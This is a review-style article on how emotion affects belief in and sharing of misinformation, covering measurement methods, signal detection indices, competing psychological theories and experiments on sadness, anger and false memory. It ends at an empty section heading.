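# Emotion and misinformation: how feelings affect what people believe and share

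## How belief, sharing and discernment are measured

Misinformation is false or misleading content of any kind, and false news is misinformation presented as news. Research on the subject grew quickly after 2016, the year of the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election as US president. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) counted more than 4,000 scientific articles on false news since Trump's election. Psychologists in the field mostly study why people believe and share false claims, and they often cite emotion as a reason for both.

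Whether studies find that emotion makes people gullible depends a good deal on what researchers measure. The everyday view that angry or frightened readers stop thinking, believe a headline and share it may be partly right, but it combines several claims. Studies need to measure belief and sharing separately, because people sometimes share headlines that they would not call true if asked. They also need to include true news, to distinguish readers who become readier to believe everything when angry from those who become worse at telling true from false. Finally, they need to specify which feelings they are testing and when those feelings arise. Some theories of feeling and judgement predict that certain unpleasant moods make people harder to fool.

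### Four meanings of "emotion"

Studies of emotion and false news examine at least four different things. Prior mood is how a person feels before seeing a claim, whatever the cause, such as irritation after a bad commute. In studies of instructed reliance on feeling, an experimenter tells participants to judge by their emotions or by reason, which may leave the emotions themselves unchanged. An emotional reaction is the feeling that a particular claim provokes in its reader. Emotional language is wording in the text that expresses feeling, such as a headline that calls a tax plan "disgusting". Such wording may not provoke any emotion in the reader, and a report of a child's death can upset almost anyone even if it is neutrally worded.

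These distinctions matter because believing a claim may well cause an emotional reaction to it, but cannot have caused a mood that came before the claim. A reader who believes a report of poisoned tap water has more reason for fear than one who thinks it is a hoax.

A single paper can study emotion in more than one way. In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) recorded the prior mood of 409 people in Study 1. In the four experiments of Study 2, they measured and manipulated how much 3,884 participants relied on emotion or on reason.

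The researchers measured prior mood with the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a standard questionnaire ("affect" covers feelings in general, including moods and emotions). It lists ten positive words, such as "enthusiastic", "inspired" and "proud", and ten negative ones, such as "scared", "hostile" and "ashamed". Participants rate how strongly they feel each one at that moment, from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely). Researchers can analyse the ratings one by one or combine them into a positive and a negative score.

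The PANAS list includes "alert", "attentive", "interested" and "determined", which Martel and colleagues concede are arguably closer to analytic thinking than to emotion, but it omits "sad" and "calm". Psychologists often describe feelings by valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and arousal (how activating they are). PANAS covers both pleasant and unpleasant feelings, but mostly those high in arousal, so a result obtained with it may not hold for low-arousal feelings such as gloom.

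### The headline experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of online experiment, typified by Study 1 by Martel and colleagues. The researchers took false headlines from Snopes, an American fact-checking website, and true ones of roughly the same date from mainstream outlets such as NPR and *The Washington Post*. In a pretest, other people had rated which party each headline favoured. The researchers used those ratings to assemble a pool of 32 headlines, half true and half false, half favourable to Democrats and half to Republicans.

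A headline is concordant for a reader if it favours their political side and discordant if it favours the other. Balancing the political slant of the true and false headlines helps separate a reader's ability to judge truth from their political preference. If most of the false headlines had favoured Republicans, a Republican who simply tended to believe news favouring their own side would have looked like a poor judge of truth.

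Each participant saw 20 headlines from the pool, each formatted as a Facebook post with a picture, byline and source. Participants rated the accuracy of each claim from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

Experiments on sharing use the same kind of items with a different question. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, used surveys in which people said whether they would consider sharing each story on social media. They left out several of their earlier studies, in which participants had rated each headline's accuracy immediately before the sharing question. Rating accuracy makes people think about accuracy more than they probably would in ordinary browsing, so many researchers randomly assign each participant to answer only one of the two questions.

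To study emotion with this procedure, researchers may measure participants' mood before the first headline, tell them to trust their feelings, ask them after each headline what they felt, or rewrite the headline in more emotional words.

How well participants seem to tell true headlines from false ones depends on which headlines a study uses, because absurd falsehoods are easier to spot than subtle ones. In *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*, Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021) warn that researchers' biases can shape the selection, and they recommend pretesting the headlines. Their own pretest covered 224 true and false headlines on US politics and COVID-19. *A New Approach to Measuring Belief in Misinfo* raises a different objection, that online readers can usually open the article, and its full text holds cues to its truth that a headline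 lacks.

### Discernment and response bias

Truth discernment is how much more a person believes true items than false ones. The usual measure is the mean accuracy rating of the true items minus the mean rating of the false items. Sharing discernment is the corresponding difference in willingness to share.

Some researchers show participants only false items and count how many they believe. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue against this design because it cannot distinguish people who are especially prone to believe falsehoods from people who tend to believe both true and false items. In studies of sharing, it cannot distinguish people who are especially prone to share false news from people who post a lot. Guay and colleagues recommend using discernment as the main outcome, then analyzing true and false items separately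 to see whether responses to one or both changed.

That second step matters because a person's answers also depend on response bias, a general tendency to call items true, or to call them false, whichever they are. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how well people pick out a signal from noise, gives each component its own number. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, apply it to headlines. Let H, the hit rate, be the proportion of true items that a person calls true, and let F, the false-alarm rate, be the proportion of false items that the person calls true. Then:

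d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(.5) is 0, larger proportions give positive numbers and smaller ones negative numbers. The index d′ ("d prime") measures how well a person tells true items from false ones, and a score of 0 means they do no better than chance. The index c measures the threshold at which the person starts to call items true. When c is 0, the person is equally likely to call a false item true and to call a true item false. The threshold is lower when c is negative, which indicates a readiness to believe, and higher when c is positive, which indicates a readiness to doubt.

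Imagine two groups of readers, one calm and one emotional.

| | Calm readers | Emotional readers |
|---|---|---|
| True items accepted (H) | 70% | 80% |
| False items accepted (F) | 30% | 40% |
| Gap | 40 points | 40 points |
| d′ | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| c | 0 | −0.29 |

The emotional readers are more credulous but no less discerning. Researchers who showed them only false headlines would have correctly measured a rise in acceptance from 30% to 40%, and would have concluded that emotion makes people fall for false news. Researchers who looked only at the gap between acceptance of true and false headlines would have correctly found it unchanged, and would have reported that emotion had no effect.

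The opposite pattern occurred in a real experiment, reported in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. When participants had to answer quickly, overall accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6%. Estimated discrimination dropped from 1.44 to 1.17 but the threshold did not change, meaning that hurried readers were a little worse at the task but no more trusting. Both indices can also change together. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, an analysis of 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people, links stronger analytical thinking to better discrimination and more caution.

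The simple gap and d′ can give different results near the ends of the scale. Readers who accept 50% of true items and 10% of false ones also have a gap of 40 points, but their d′ is 1.28, well above the calm readers' 1.05. Perfect scores also need a correction, because z(1) is infinite. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard one, which replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of headlines. A person who accepts all ten of ten true headlines therefore gets a rate of .95.

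### Why the share of false items matters

Half the items in a typical experiment are false, but Martel and colleagues cite an estimate that fake news makes up less than half a per cent of Americans' daily media diet. A shift in response bias therefore has different consequences outside the laboratory than in an experiment.

If the calm and emotional readers from the earlier example judge 200 items, 100 of them false, each group misjudges 60. The calm readers reject 30 true items and believe 30 false ones, while the emotional readers reject 20 true items and believe 40 false ones. If only one of the 200 is false, the calm readers still misjudge about 60, nearly all of them true items that they reject. The emotional readers misjudge about 40, so by this count the more credulous group has more accurate beliefs.

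The count gives every mistake equal weight, which is hard to defend when one false story concerns a dangerous cure and the true ones concern local sport. Guay and colleagues ask researchers to state such weightings before they run the experiment. They also conclude that an intervention that makes people doubt everything a little more can do net harm, because most of what people then doubt is true.

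In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) tested whether the proportion of false headlines affects how participants judge news. They varied it from 17% to 83% in two experiments with 2,735 US participants. Accuracy ratings and discernment did not change. As the proportion rose, participants trusted the news less and became more overconfident about their ability to tell true from false. The half-and-half design therefore probably does little to distort accuracy ratings within a session, though it does not show how often people encounter false news in daily life.

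Researchers use browsing records to estimate exposure to untrustworthy websites. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, analysed more than 7.5 million website visits by 1,151 American adults. They estimate that 26.2% of Americans were exposed to such sites around the 2020 election, down from 44.3% in 2016. By 2024 the figure was about 16%, according to a conference report by Bruns (2026), *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites*. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, based on 6 million visits, reports that the people who still visited such sites in 2024 did so more often, and that AI-generated sites accounted for only a small fraction of the exposure.

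These are counts of website visits. They miss false claims that people come across in posts, videos and private messages, so they probably understate total exposure to misinformation.

### How well people judge news without any emotional push

Showing that emotion changes judgement requires a baseline. The best estimate of that baseline comes from a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, which pools 303 effects from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. It includes only neutral control conditions.

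People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, with an average Cohen's d of 1.12. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and is unrelated to d′. The difference in ratings was positive in 298 of the 303 effects. Among participants whose individual answers were available, about 80% rated true items as more accurate than false ones on average.

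Pfänder and Altay also calculated a scepticism bias, which is how far ratings of true news fall below the top of the scale minus how far ratings of false news rise above the bottom. In the worked example, the calm readers have a bias of 0 (30 minus 30) and the emotional readers have a bias of −20 points (20 minus 40). The real average was positive (d = 0.32), so people doubted true news somewhat more than they believed false news. If readers usually start with this bias, a feeling that made them more trusting would first correct their excess doubt.

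Whether headlines matched people's politics affected their bias but had little effect on discernment. People showed no clear bias on headlines that matched their politics (−0.20, with a confidence interval that just includes zero), but they were clearly too sceptical of headlines that opposed their politics (0.58).

Results also depend on the response scale and how headlines are presented. Discernment averaged 1.28 on four-point scales and 0.37 lower where participants could only answer yes or no. Participants were also more sceptical of headlines shown with a picture and a summary line than of headlines shown alone. If one study finds a small effect of emotion and another finds none, the discrepancy may therefore be partly due to these differences in format.

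The scepticism result is the less certain of the two main findings. Nearly all the studies used false items that fact-checkers had already picked out, and those may be easier to recognise than the average falsehood. Three papers instead used new headlines, collected automatically from media outlets and checked soon after publication. Across their 53 effects and 10,170 participants, all in the United States, discernment was lower and the bias was towards credulity. Being asked to rate accuracy may also have made participants more careful than they are when scrolling.

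### Stated and actual sharing

Most experiments on sharing record what people say they would share, which may differ from what they actually share. People may misjudge their own habits, paid survey participants may differ from ordinary social media users, and surveys do not show participants which friends have already liked or shared a story.

Mosleh and colleagues compared how willing 993 people said they were to share each headline with how often it was actually shared on Twitter. The correlation across headlines was about .45. An increase of roughly 20 percentage points in the proportion of participants willing to share a headline was associated with ten times as many shares on Twitter. Participants were less willing to share false headlines than true ones, and false headlines were also shared less on Twitter. The amount of emotional language in a headline predicted neither measure, but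 with fewer than 70 headlines, the study had little chance of detecting a weak relationship.

The findings from Mosleh and colleagues are decent support for using surveys to learn which headlines will be shared, but much weaker support for conclusions about who shares them, because the researchers could not observe whether the people who said they would share a headline were the ones who posted it. *Who shares fake news on social media?*, a study of vaccine and infertility claims in sub-Saharan Africa, measured both stated intentions and actual sharing, and the two measures gave different results. For accidental sharing of fake news, people in their forties were no more likely than younger participants to say they would share, but they were about 6 percentage points more likely to say so and then do it.

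Mosleh and colleagues point out that even where unprompted sharing intentions track real sharing, a manipulation that changes survey answers may not change behaviour on a platform. This is a problem for experiments on emotion, because a few minutes of anger induced in a questionnaire may affect what a person posts quite differently from an evening of anger induced by a feed.

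## How a feeling can enter a judgement of truth

An angry reader might believe a false headline because the anger seems to confirm it, because anger makes them stop checking before they discover it is false, or because the headline favours a party they now want to defend. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed theories for each of these explanations, and they disagree about which feelings make people easier to fool. Most of the theories come from research on other judgements, such as how satisfied people are with their lives or how likely they think they are to have a heart attack, so applying them to news requires extra and sometimes large assumptions.

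### Taking a feeling as evidence

According to feelings-as-information theory, which the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore began to develop in the early 1980s, people often judge a thing by how they feel while thinking about it. This is sensible if the thing itself caused the feeling, because the feeling is then good evidence of the person's own response. But people notice their feelings more easily than the causes, as Schwarz (2010) explains in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, and they tend to assume that a feeling is about whatever they are attending to. A reader still irritated by the drive home may mistake that irritation for a reaction to a headline about a corrupt mayor, and so find the story more convincing.

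If this is right, a mood should stop affecting a judgement once the person blames it on something else. Schwarz and Clore tested that prediction in two experiments in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In the first, 61 undergraduates described a happy or sad event from their lives vividly enough to bring the mood back. The experimenters told some of them that the odd little room they were sitting in tended to make people feel elated, and told others that it made people feel depressed. Sad participants who had been told the room was depressing rated their satisfaction with life about as high as people who had not been put in any mood. Those who had been told it was elating gave especially low ratings. Both groups had just been dwelling on a sad memory, so the memory alone cannot explain the difference. What happy participants were told about the room made no such difference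 to their ratings.

In the second and more famous experiment, an interviewer pretending to be from out of town telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People said they were less satisfied on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather.

*Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) describes two later analyses, both much larger than the 1983 study, that found no effect of weather on life satisfaction. One used about 90,000 observations from Australia and the other a million people in the United States. The original effect was also implausibly large, at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, compared with a gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. Schwarz pointed out to Simonsohn that the 1983 study concerned the misattribution of mood, which the later analyses did not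 measure. Simonsohn agrees that the failures do not refute the theory. However, they remove its best-known support, so it now depends on laboratory studies in which experimenters create a mood and then offer a false explanation for it.

One of those studies was about persuasion, which is closer to misinformation than life satisfaction is. As Schwarz describes it, a frightening message did not change people's attitudes if they believed their fear was a side effect of a pill. If they believed the pill would calm them, the message affected them more than usual, presumably because fear they felt despite a tranquilliser seemed well founded.

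Applied to headlines, the theory mainly predicts changes in response bias. A reader's prior mood doesn't depend on whether the next headline is true, so it should raise or lower belief in true and false headlines alike. Whether belief rises or falls depends on what the headline is about. Schwarz cites a finding that happy people rated a sad story less favourably than sad people did, apparently because a sad story that left them cheerful had failed. For the same reason, a cheerful reader might find news of a disaster unconvincing, while a frightened reader might readily believe it. Feelings also influence judgement more when people are short of time, care little about the answer or know little about the subject, all of which are common on social media.

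Schwarz reviews a finding that people who name a specific feeling stop applying it to unrelated judgements, because naming it leads them to think about its cause. Measuring mood with the PANAS before showing the first headline could therefore weaken the effect researchers hope to detect, so a null result from such a design is less informative than it looks.

Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed a related idea, the affect heuristic, to explain how people judge risks. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and in this one people use their emotional reaction to the thing itself in place of an assessment of the facts. Someone with warm feelings about solar power may conclude that its benefits are large and its risks small without looking into either. A news reader who took the same shortcut would believe claims they want to be true and reject those they don't. A reader may want even a report of fraud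 to be true if the accused is a politician they detest.

Schwarz doubts that studies of emotional reactions can demonstrate this shortcut, because whatever provokes the reaction also gives the person reasons to believe or doubt the claim. A reader who detests the politician probably also remembers earlier scandals, and those memories could make the new report plausible even if the feeling had no effect. Experimenters who create a mood with an unrelated film or memory know that the mood carries no information about the claim, but they cannot be sure of this when the claim itself causes the feeling. This objection applies to any study that asks people how a headline made them feel and then correlates their answers with belief.

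### Mood and scrutiny

Feelings may also affect how carefully people think. Schwarz and others argue that a good mood signals a safe situation, where people can rely on general knowledge, habit and first impressions, while a bad mood signals a problem, so people attend to the details in front of them. The influence again comes from the mood people were already in, but here it changes how much they check a claim and doesn't directly affect whether they judge it true.

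Schwarz and colleagues came to this view by accident. They had expected sad people to think less carefully, because working out why they were sad would distract them. To test this, they put participants in a happy or sad mood and gave them either strong or weak arguments for a position. People who examine the arguments should find the strong ones more persuasive, so similar responses to both suggest little scrutiny. The sad participants turned out to think more carefully than the happy ones. Schwarz says this finding has been frequently replicated.

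Comparing strong with weak arguments is much like comparing true with false headlines, so the processing-style theory predicts that sad readers should tell true from false better than happy ones. Feelings-as-information in its original form makes no prediction about discernment. Sad readers may also believe less overall, if careful readers ask for more evidence before they accept anything. The social psychologist Joseph Forgas has made the strongest case for these benefits of sadness. *Can Sadness Be Good for you* (Forgas, 2014) treats clearer thinking as one of several benefits of negative moods, and Forgas and others have tested in separate experiments whether sadness makes people less gullible.

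The effect may be weaker with headlines than with arguments. A headline offers little to scrutinise, so extra care may not help a reader who has no relevant knowledge. Schwarz also notes that explicit instructions can override the effect of mood on thinking. Headline experiments usually ask participants to rate accuracy, which may make happy people check as carefully as sad ones.

### Why anger and fear may differ

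Anger, fear and sadness are all unpleasant, so a theory based only on valence gives no reason to expect them to have different effects. Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, proposed that each emotion carries its own set of appraisals, meaning judgements about the situation that caused it. They drew on earlier work that distinguishes emotions by certainty, pleasantness, attention, control, anticipated effort and responsibility. An angry person is sure about what happened, holds someone else responsible and believes that people, not circumstances, control events. A frightened person is unsure what will happen and feels that circumstances are in control.

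Lerner and Keltner argue that these appraisals carry over to unrelated events until the person has dealt with the original problem. They call this an appraisal tendency. In one study they cite, people made angry by one event were quicker to blame other people for the next, while sad people were more inclined to blame circumstances.

Lerner and Keltner tested the theory on judgements of risk in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). They found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and avoided risks, while angry people made optimistic estimates and sought risks. In this, angry people were more like happy people than like fearful ones. The pattern held both for emotions that the experimenters induced and for people's general dispositions. Schwarz describes a national survey with a similar result, conducted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. People asked to focus on their fear gave higher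 estimates of risk and planned more precautions, while people asked to focus on their anger gave lower estimates and planned fewer.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four experiments from 2001 with 780 Americans and confirmed only part of the pattern. With the other emotions held constant, people prone to anger were more optimistic about their futures overall, and people prone to fear were less so. For negative events alone, such as a heart attack or a stolen car, both groups were more pessimistic, as a valence theory would predict. The link between anger and optimism also depends on holding the other emotions constant. Without that adjustment, proneness to anger had almost no correlation with optimism about positive events (r = .06) and was associated with pessimism about negative ones (r = −.28).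 Chambers (2024), who handled the peer review, titled the published recommendation "Mixed evidence", which seems fair. The replication left out the one experiment in which Lerner and Keltner had induced the emotions, so it did not test whether a passing burst of anger changes judgement.

None of these studies asked people whether a claim was true. If the theory extends to news through content, anger should make people more likely to believe claims that blame somebody, and fear should make them more likely to believe claims that something bad is about to happen. The theory could also extend to news through certainty. Tiedens and Linton argued in 2001 that people who feel certain see less need to think carefully, whatever emotion made them certain. Anger and happiness would then both reduce discernment, while fear and sadness would improve it. The processing-style theory groups anger with sadness,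 so comparing angry readers with sad ones would distinguish the two theories much better than comparing any unpleasant mood with a pleasant one.

Political scientists have a different reason to separate anger from fear. George Marcus, Michael MacKuen and colleagues developed affective intelligence theory to explain how citizens make political decisions. They argue that people in familiar circumstances rely on habits, including party loyalty, and that enthusiasm keeps those habits going. An unfamiliar threat causes anxiety, which interrupts the habits and prompts people to look for new information. Anger is a response to a familiar opponent, whom people already have a habitual way of dealing with, so it strengthens their reliance on existing loyalties.

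In this theory, an emotion about politics, whether a prior mood or a reaction to a particular story, changes how much people use party loyalty as a guide. An angry partisan should become readier to believe headlines that favour their party and to reject those that go against it, while an anxious partisan should rely less on which side a headline favours. Whether that helps anxious people tell true from false depends on the information available, since someone who looks for answers about a new disease may well find rumours. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect anxious people to change their minds than to expect them to be right.

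### Repetition and the feeling of ease

Some feelings that affect belief are hardly emotions. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, participants read statements, often obscure trivia, and later rate the truth of a mix of old and new ones.

The main explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. Repetition makes a statement easier to read and understand. People take that ease as a sign that the statement is familiar, and familiarity as a sign that it is true. Other things that make a statement easier to read can have the same effect. Schwarz describes an experiment in which people were more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" when the colour of the print made them easy to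 read. Another explanation, compatible with fluency, is the referential theory that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, so that the statement fits better with what the person knows.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies reported larger effects than large ones, as often happens when researchers publish small studies only if they find an effect. The uncorrected average, measured as Hedges' g (Cohen's d adjusted for small samples), was 0.57, according to their *Supplementary Information*. It fell to 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44, after a correction that estimates what very precise studies would find.

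The estimate for news headlines was only 0.17, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.34. If ratings follow a normal distribution, an effect of that size would place the average repeated headline above about 57% of new ones. Ye and colleagues suggest that headline studies often use items less ambiguous than trivia, and that the look of a social media post may make readers more skeptical. The figure of 0.37 therefore overestimates how much repetition adds to belief in false news, at least over the one or two exposures of a typical experiment.

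Repetition raised belief in both true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33), and the difference was not significant after the researchers controlled for other features of the studies. In signal detection theory, this looks like a change in response bias. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* partly supports this reading. The study models each decision as a gradual build-up of evidence towards "true" or "false". When the model included only the time people took to answer, repetition moved the starting point towards "true" but did not speed up the build-up. When the model included reading time as well, repetition also sped up the build-up of evidence for "true".

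Outside the laboratory, even a pure change in bias can affect how well people tell true from false, because true and false stories do not circulate equally. If a reader sees one false story twenty times and each true story once, only the false story becomes more believable through repetition. If most of what people read is accurate, repetition more often helps true stories. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* argues that believing repeated statements more is rational for this reason, and shows with a formal model that doing so improves accuracy when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes.

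The effect of repetition varies greatly with what people do when they first encounter a statement. In the analysis by Ye and colleagues, the effect was 0.47 when participants had simply read the statements and 0.42 when they had done some unrelated task with them, but only 0.10 when they had judged their truth. Telling participants that some statements might be false had no detectable effect. Cues that a particular statement was false, such as an unreliable source or a later correction, reversed the average effect to −0.18, so people believed repeated statements slightly less than new ones. Plain "false" labels did not reliably reverse the effect, though this finding is based on only five effects.

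Fluency, the feeling that a claim is easy to read, seems to influence judgements of truth separately from the mild pleasure it brings. The affect heuristic suggests that this pleasure might itself make a claim seem true. In *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*, Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) tested this explanation in three studies. Positivity did affect how true people thought statements were, but it did not account for the effect of repetition.

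Mood may still affect how much people trust that feeling. Koch and Forgas (2012) tested this with statements that were easy or hard to read, so their study concerns visual fluency and bears only indirectly on repetition. When judging truth, people in a bad mood relied less on ease of reading than people in a good mood did. Schwarz reports a similar result for memory, in which happy people relied on how easily examples came to mind, while sad people relied on the examples themselves. Both findings fit the processing-style theory and suggest that sad readers would be less inclined to believe a familiar claim, whether it was true or false.

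### Believing by default, or checking first

These theories have an underlying disagreement about what people do with a claim before any feeling is involved. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert revived the philosopher Baruch Spinoza's idea that people believe a claim in the act of understanding it. In this view, rejecting the claim is a second step that takes time and attention. The sequence resembles dual-process theories of fast and slow thinking.

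Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in 1990. Their participants read supposed definitions of Hopi words, and after each one saw the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone interrupted them and they had to press a button. Interruption made people more likely to remember false definitions as true, but not true ones as false. On this view, any emotion strong enough to take up attention should make people more credulous and reduce their discernment, because it interferes only with the rejection of falsehoods.

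Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argue instead that people check claims as they take them in, judging how well each claim fits what they already know and whether its source is competent and honest. People may still accept a surprising claim if someone gives them good reasons. Mercier calls this open vigilance. He expects distracted people to rely more on their existing views and reject more claims, because they are less able to recognise when a surprising claim deserves belief.

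Participants could not check Gilbert's definitions against their own knowledge, because none of them knew any Hopi. When Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann used claims about familiar matters in 2009, readers with strong background knowledge rejected false ones even when distracted. The scepticism bias that Pfänder and Altay found is also some evidence for vigilance, as is the time-pressure experiment, in which hurry did not make people more trusting. But someone scrolling through a feed has not been asked about accuracy and may never reach Gilbert's second step. The large effect of repetition after passive reading is at least compatible with his view.

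People can still believe false news despite open vigilance. A false claim will pass the check if it fits a mistaken belief or comes from a source the reader wrongly trusts. The prediction about emotion is only that fear or anger alone should not make people accept a claim they would otherwise find implausible.

### What each theory predicts

The table applies the theories to how people judge headlines. "Credulity" means a general readiness to call items true, unless the entry is about a particular type of claim. Several entries extend theories that their proponents tested only on risk, persuasion or voting. The entries for the affect heuristic are about emotional reactions to the claim, and those for affective intelligence theory are about emotions about politics. The rest are about the reader's mood before seeing the headline, although default belief and open vigilance apply to any feeling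 that distracts the reader.

| Theory | Outcome | Anger | Fear | Sadness | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings-as-information | Credulity | Higher for claims of wrongdoing | Higher for claims of danger | Lower for good news | Higher for good news |
| | Discernment | No direct change | No direct change | No direct change | No direct change |
| Affect heuristic | Credulity | Lower for the claim that provokes it | Lower for the claim that provokes it | Lower for the claim that provokes it | Higher for the claim that provokes it |
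| | Discernment | Higher if false claims provoke more of it | Higher if false claims provoke more of it | Higher if false claims provoke more of it | Lower if false claims provoke more of it |
| Processing style | Credulity | Lower, if only valence matters | Lower, if only valence matters | Lower | Higher |
| | Discernment | Higher, if only valence matters | Higher, if only valence matters | Higher | Lower |
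| Appraisal tendencies | Credulity | Higher for claims that blame someone | Higher for claims of danger | Higher for claims that blame circumstances | No clear prediction |
| | Discernment | Lower, if certainty reduces checking | Higher, if uncertainty increases checking | Higher, if uncertainty increases checking | Lower, if certainty reduces checking |
| Affective intelligence | Credulity | Higher for concordant claims, lower for discordant ones | Less dependent on party | No separate prediction | Still dependent on party |
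| | Discernment | Lower where party loyalty misleads | Higher if good information is available | No separate prediction | Little change |
| Default belief | Credulity | Higher if it distracts | Higher if it distracts | Higher if it distracts | Higher if it distracts |
| | Discernment | Lower if it distracts | Lower if it distracts | Lower if it distracts | Lower if it distracts |
| Open vigilance | Credulity | No higher, perhaps lower | No higher, perhaps lower | No higher, perhaps lower | No higher, perhaps lower |
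| | Discernment | Lower if readers reject more true claims | Lower if readers reject more true claims | Lower if readers reject more true claims | Lower if readers reject more true claims |

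## Mood before reading and reliance on emotion

Most experiments on mood and gullibility use material other than news. Experimenters make people happy, sad or angry, often with a film clip or a memory, and then test whether they accept something false. The results suggest that sadness makes people harder to fool. Weaker evidence suggests that anger makes them easier to fool. It is much less clear whether either finding applies to headlines. In the best-known study of mood and false news, both pleasant and unpleasant feelings were associated with more belief in false headlines, but a later study found almost no link.

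### Sadness and the detection of lies

In 2008 Joseph Forgas and Rebekah East tested whether mood affects how well people detect lies. According to Forgas's *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, participants watched a film that put them in a good, neutral or bad mood, then saw videos of people denying a theft. Half of the people in the videos were lying, and everyone filmed could win free cinema tickets if viewers believed them.

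Only the participants in a bad mood detected deception better than chance. Suspicion alone would not explain this, because it would also have led them to accuse more of the honest people. The result looks like better discernment, which the processing-style theory predicts for sad people. Forgas doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how much mood mattered.

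*The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection* supports the finding and offers a reason for it. People detect lies better when they attend to what a speaker says than when they watch for gestures and other nonverbal cues, and feelings-as-information theory predicts that sad people attend more to what is said. If this is why sadness helps people detect lies, it may help less with news, because a headline has no gestures or tone of voice to distract readers. The picture in a social media post might still distract a happy reader in a similar way.

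Some other experiments Forgas describes measured only credulity. In one, people in a good mood were more likely than people in a bad mood to accept facial expressions as genuine, but the faces all belonged to professional actors. In another, people in a good mood found more meaning in nonsense sentences made of New Age or psychological jargon. There were no meaningful sentences for comparison, so the ratings cannot show whether happy people were worse at judging meaning or just rated sentences more generously. However, Forgas also reports a separate signal detection analysis in which happy participants were worse than sad ones at telling correct from misleading information.

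Forgas also presents Koch and Forgas's experiment on easy and hard-to-read statements as a study of "fake news" and urban myths. Its 30 statements were closer to trivia, such as the claim that horseshoe crabs have copper in their blood instead of iron. Few people care whether that is true, and it has little to do with party loyalty. In a review of these studies, *Happy Believers and Sad Skeptics?*, Forgas limits the claim about mood to situations that require close attention to the information at hand, which may not include scrolling through a feed.

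### Anger and memory for false details

Memory experiments allow a rough comparison between sadness and anger. In the standard procedure, people witness an event, later receive false details about it, and then take a memory test. Forgas, Laham and Vargas (2005) reported three such experiments in *Mood effects on eyewitness memory*. In one, students in a lecture hall saw a staged incident between the lecturer and a female intruder. A week later, the researchers put the students in a good or bad mood and asked them misleading questions, such as one that mentioned a brown coat the intruder had not worn. A bad mood made students less likely to add such details to their memories, while a good mood made them more likely to.

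Greenstein and Franklin (2020), in *Anger Increases Susceptibility to Misinformation*, used the same basic procedure with anger. They showed 97 undergraduates eight minutes of the comedy *Defending Your Life*, and analysed data from 72 of them after excluding people who had already seen the film, had not finished the study or had very poor memory scores. For 12 minutes after the clip, an experimenter gave each participant a series of tasks. The experimenter was polite to half of the participants, but was insulting and disorganised with the rest, losing documents and repeatedly interrupting them.

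Participants then answered 40 questions about the film, 20 of which contained a false detail in passing. To keep the anger going, the researchers had the angry group write for 12 minutes about a time someone had made them angry, while the neutral group wrote about a visit to a museum. In a surprise test, participants read 80 details and said whether each had come from the film, the questions, both or neither.

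The angry group attributed false details from the questions to the film more often, by about half a standard deviation (p = .041). Anger did not affect how well they identified the source of details that had been in the film. They also answered faster and with more confidence. More confident people were more accurate in the neutral group (r = .47) but less accurate in the angry group (r = −.46).

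A theory based only on valence cannot explain why sadness and anger had opposite effects. Appraisal theory explains this better because it treats anger as an emotion of certainty, which fits the speed and confidence of the angry participants. However, the results for sadness and anger come from separate experiments, which used different events and different ways of creating the mood. Greenstein and Franklin had no sad group, so they could not show that anger differs from other unpleasant moods. Their final sample was also slightly smaller than the 75 people they had calculated they needed, and their main result only just reached the usual significance threshold of .05.

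Both studies measured memory. A person who wrongly thinks a detail came from the film has lost track of where they learned it. They have not judged whether the detail is plausible or its source honest, as someone must when deciding whether to believe a headline.

### Mood before a set of headlines

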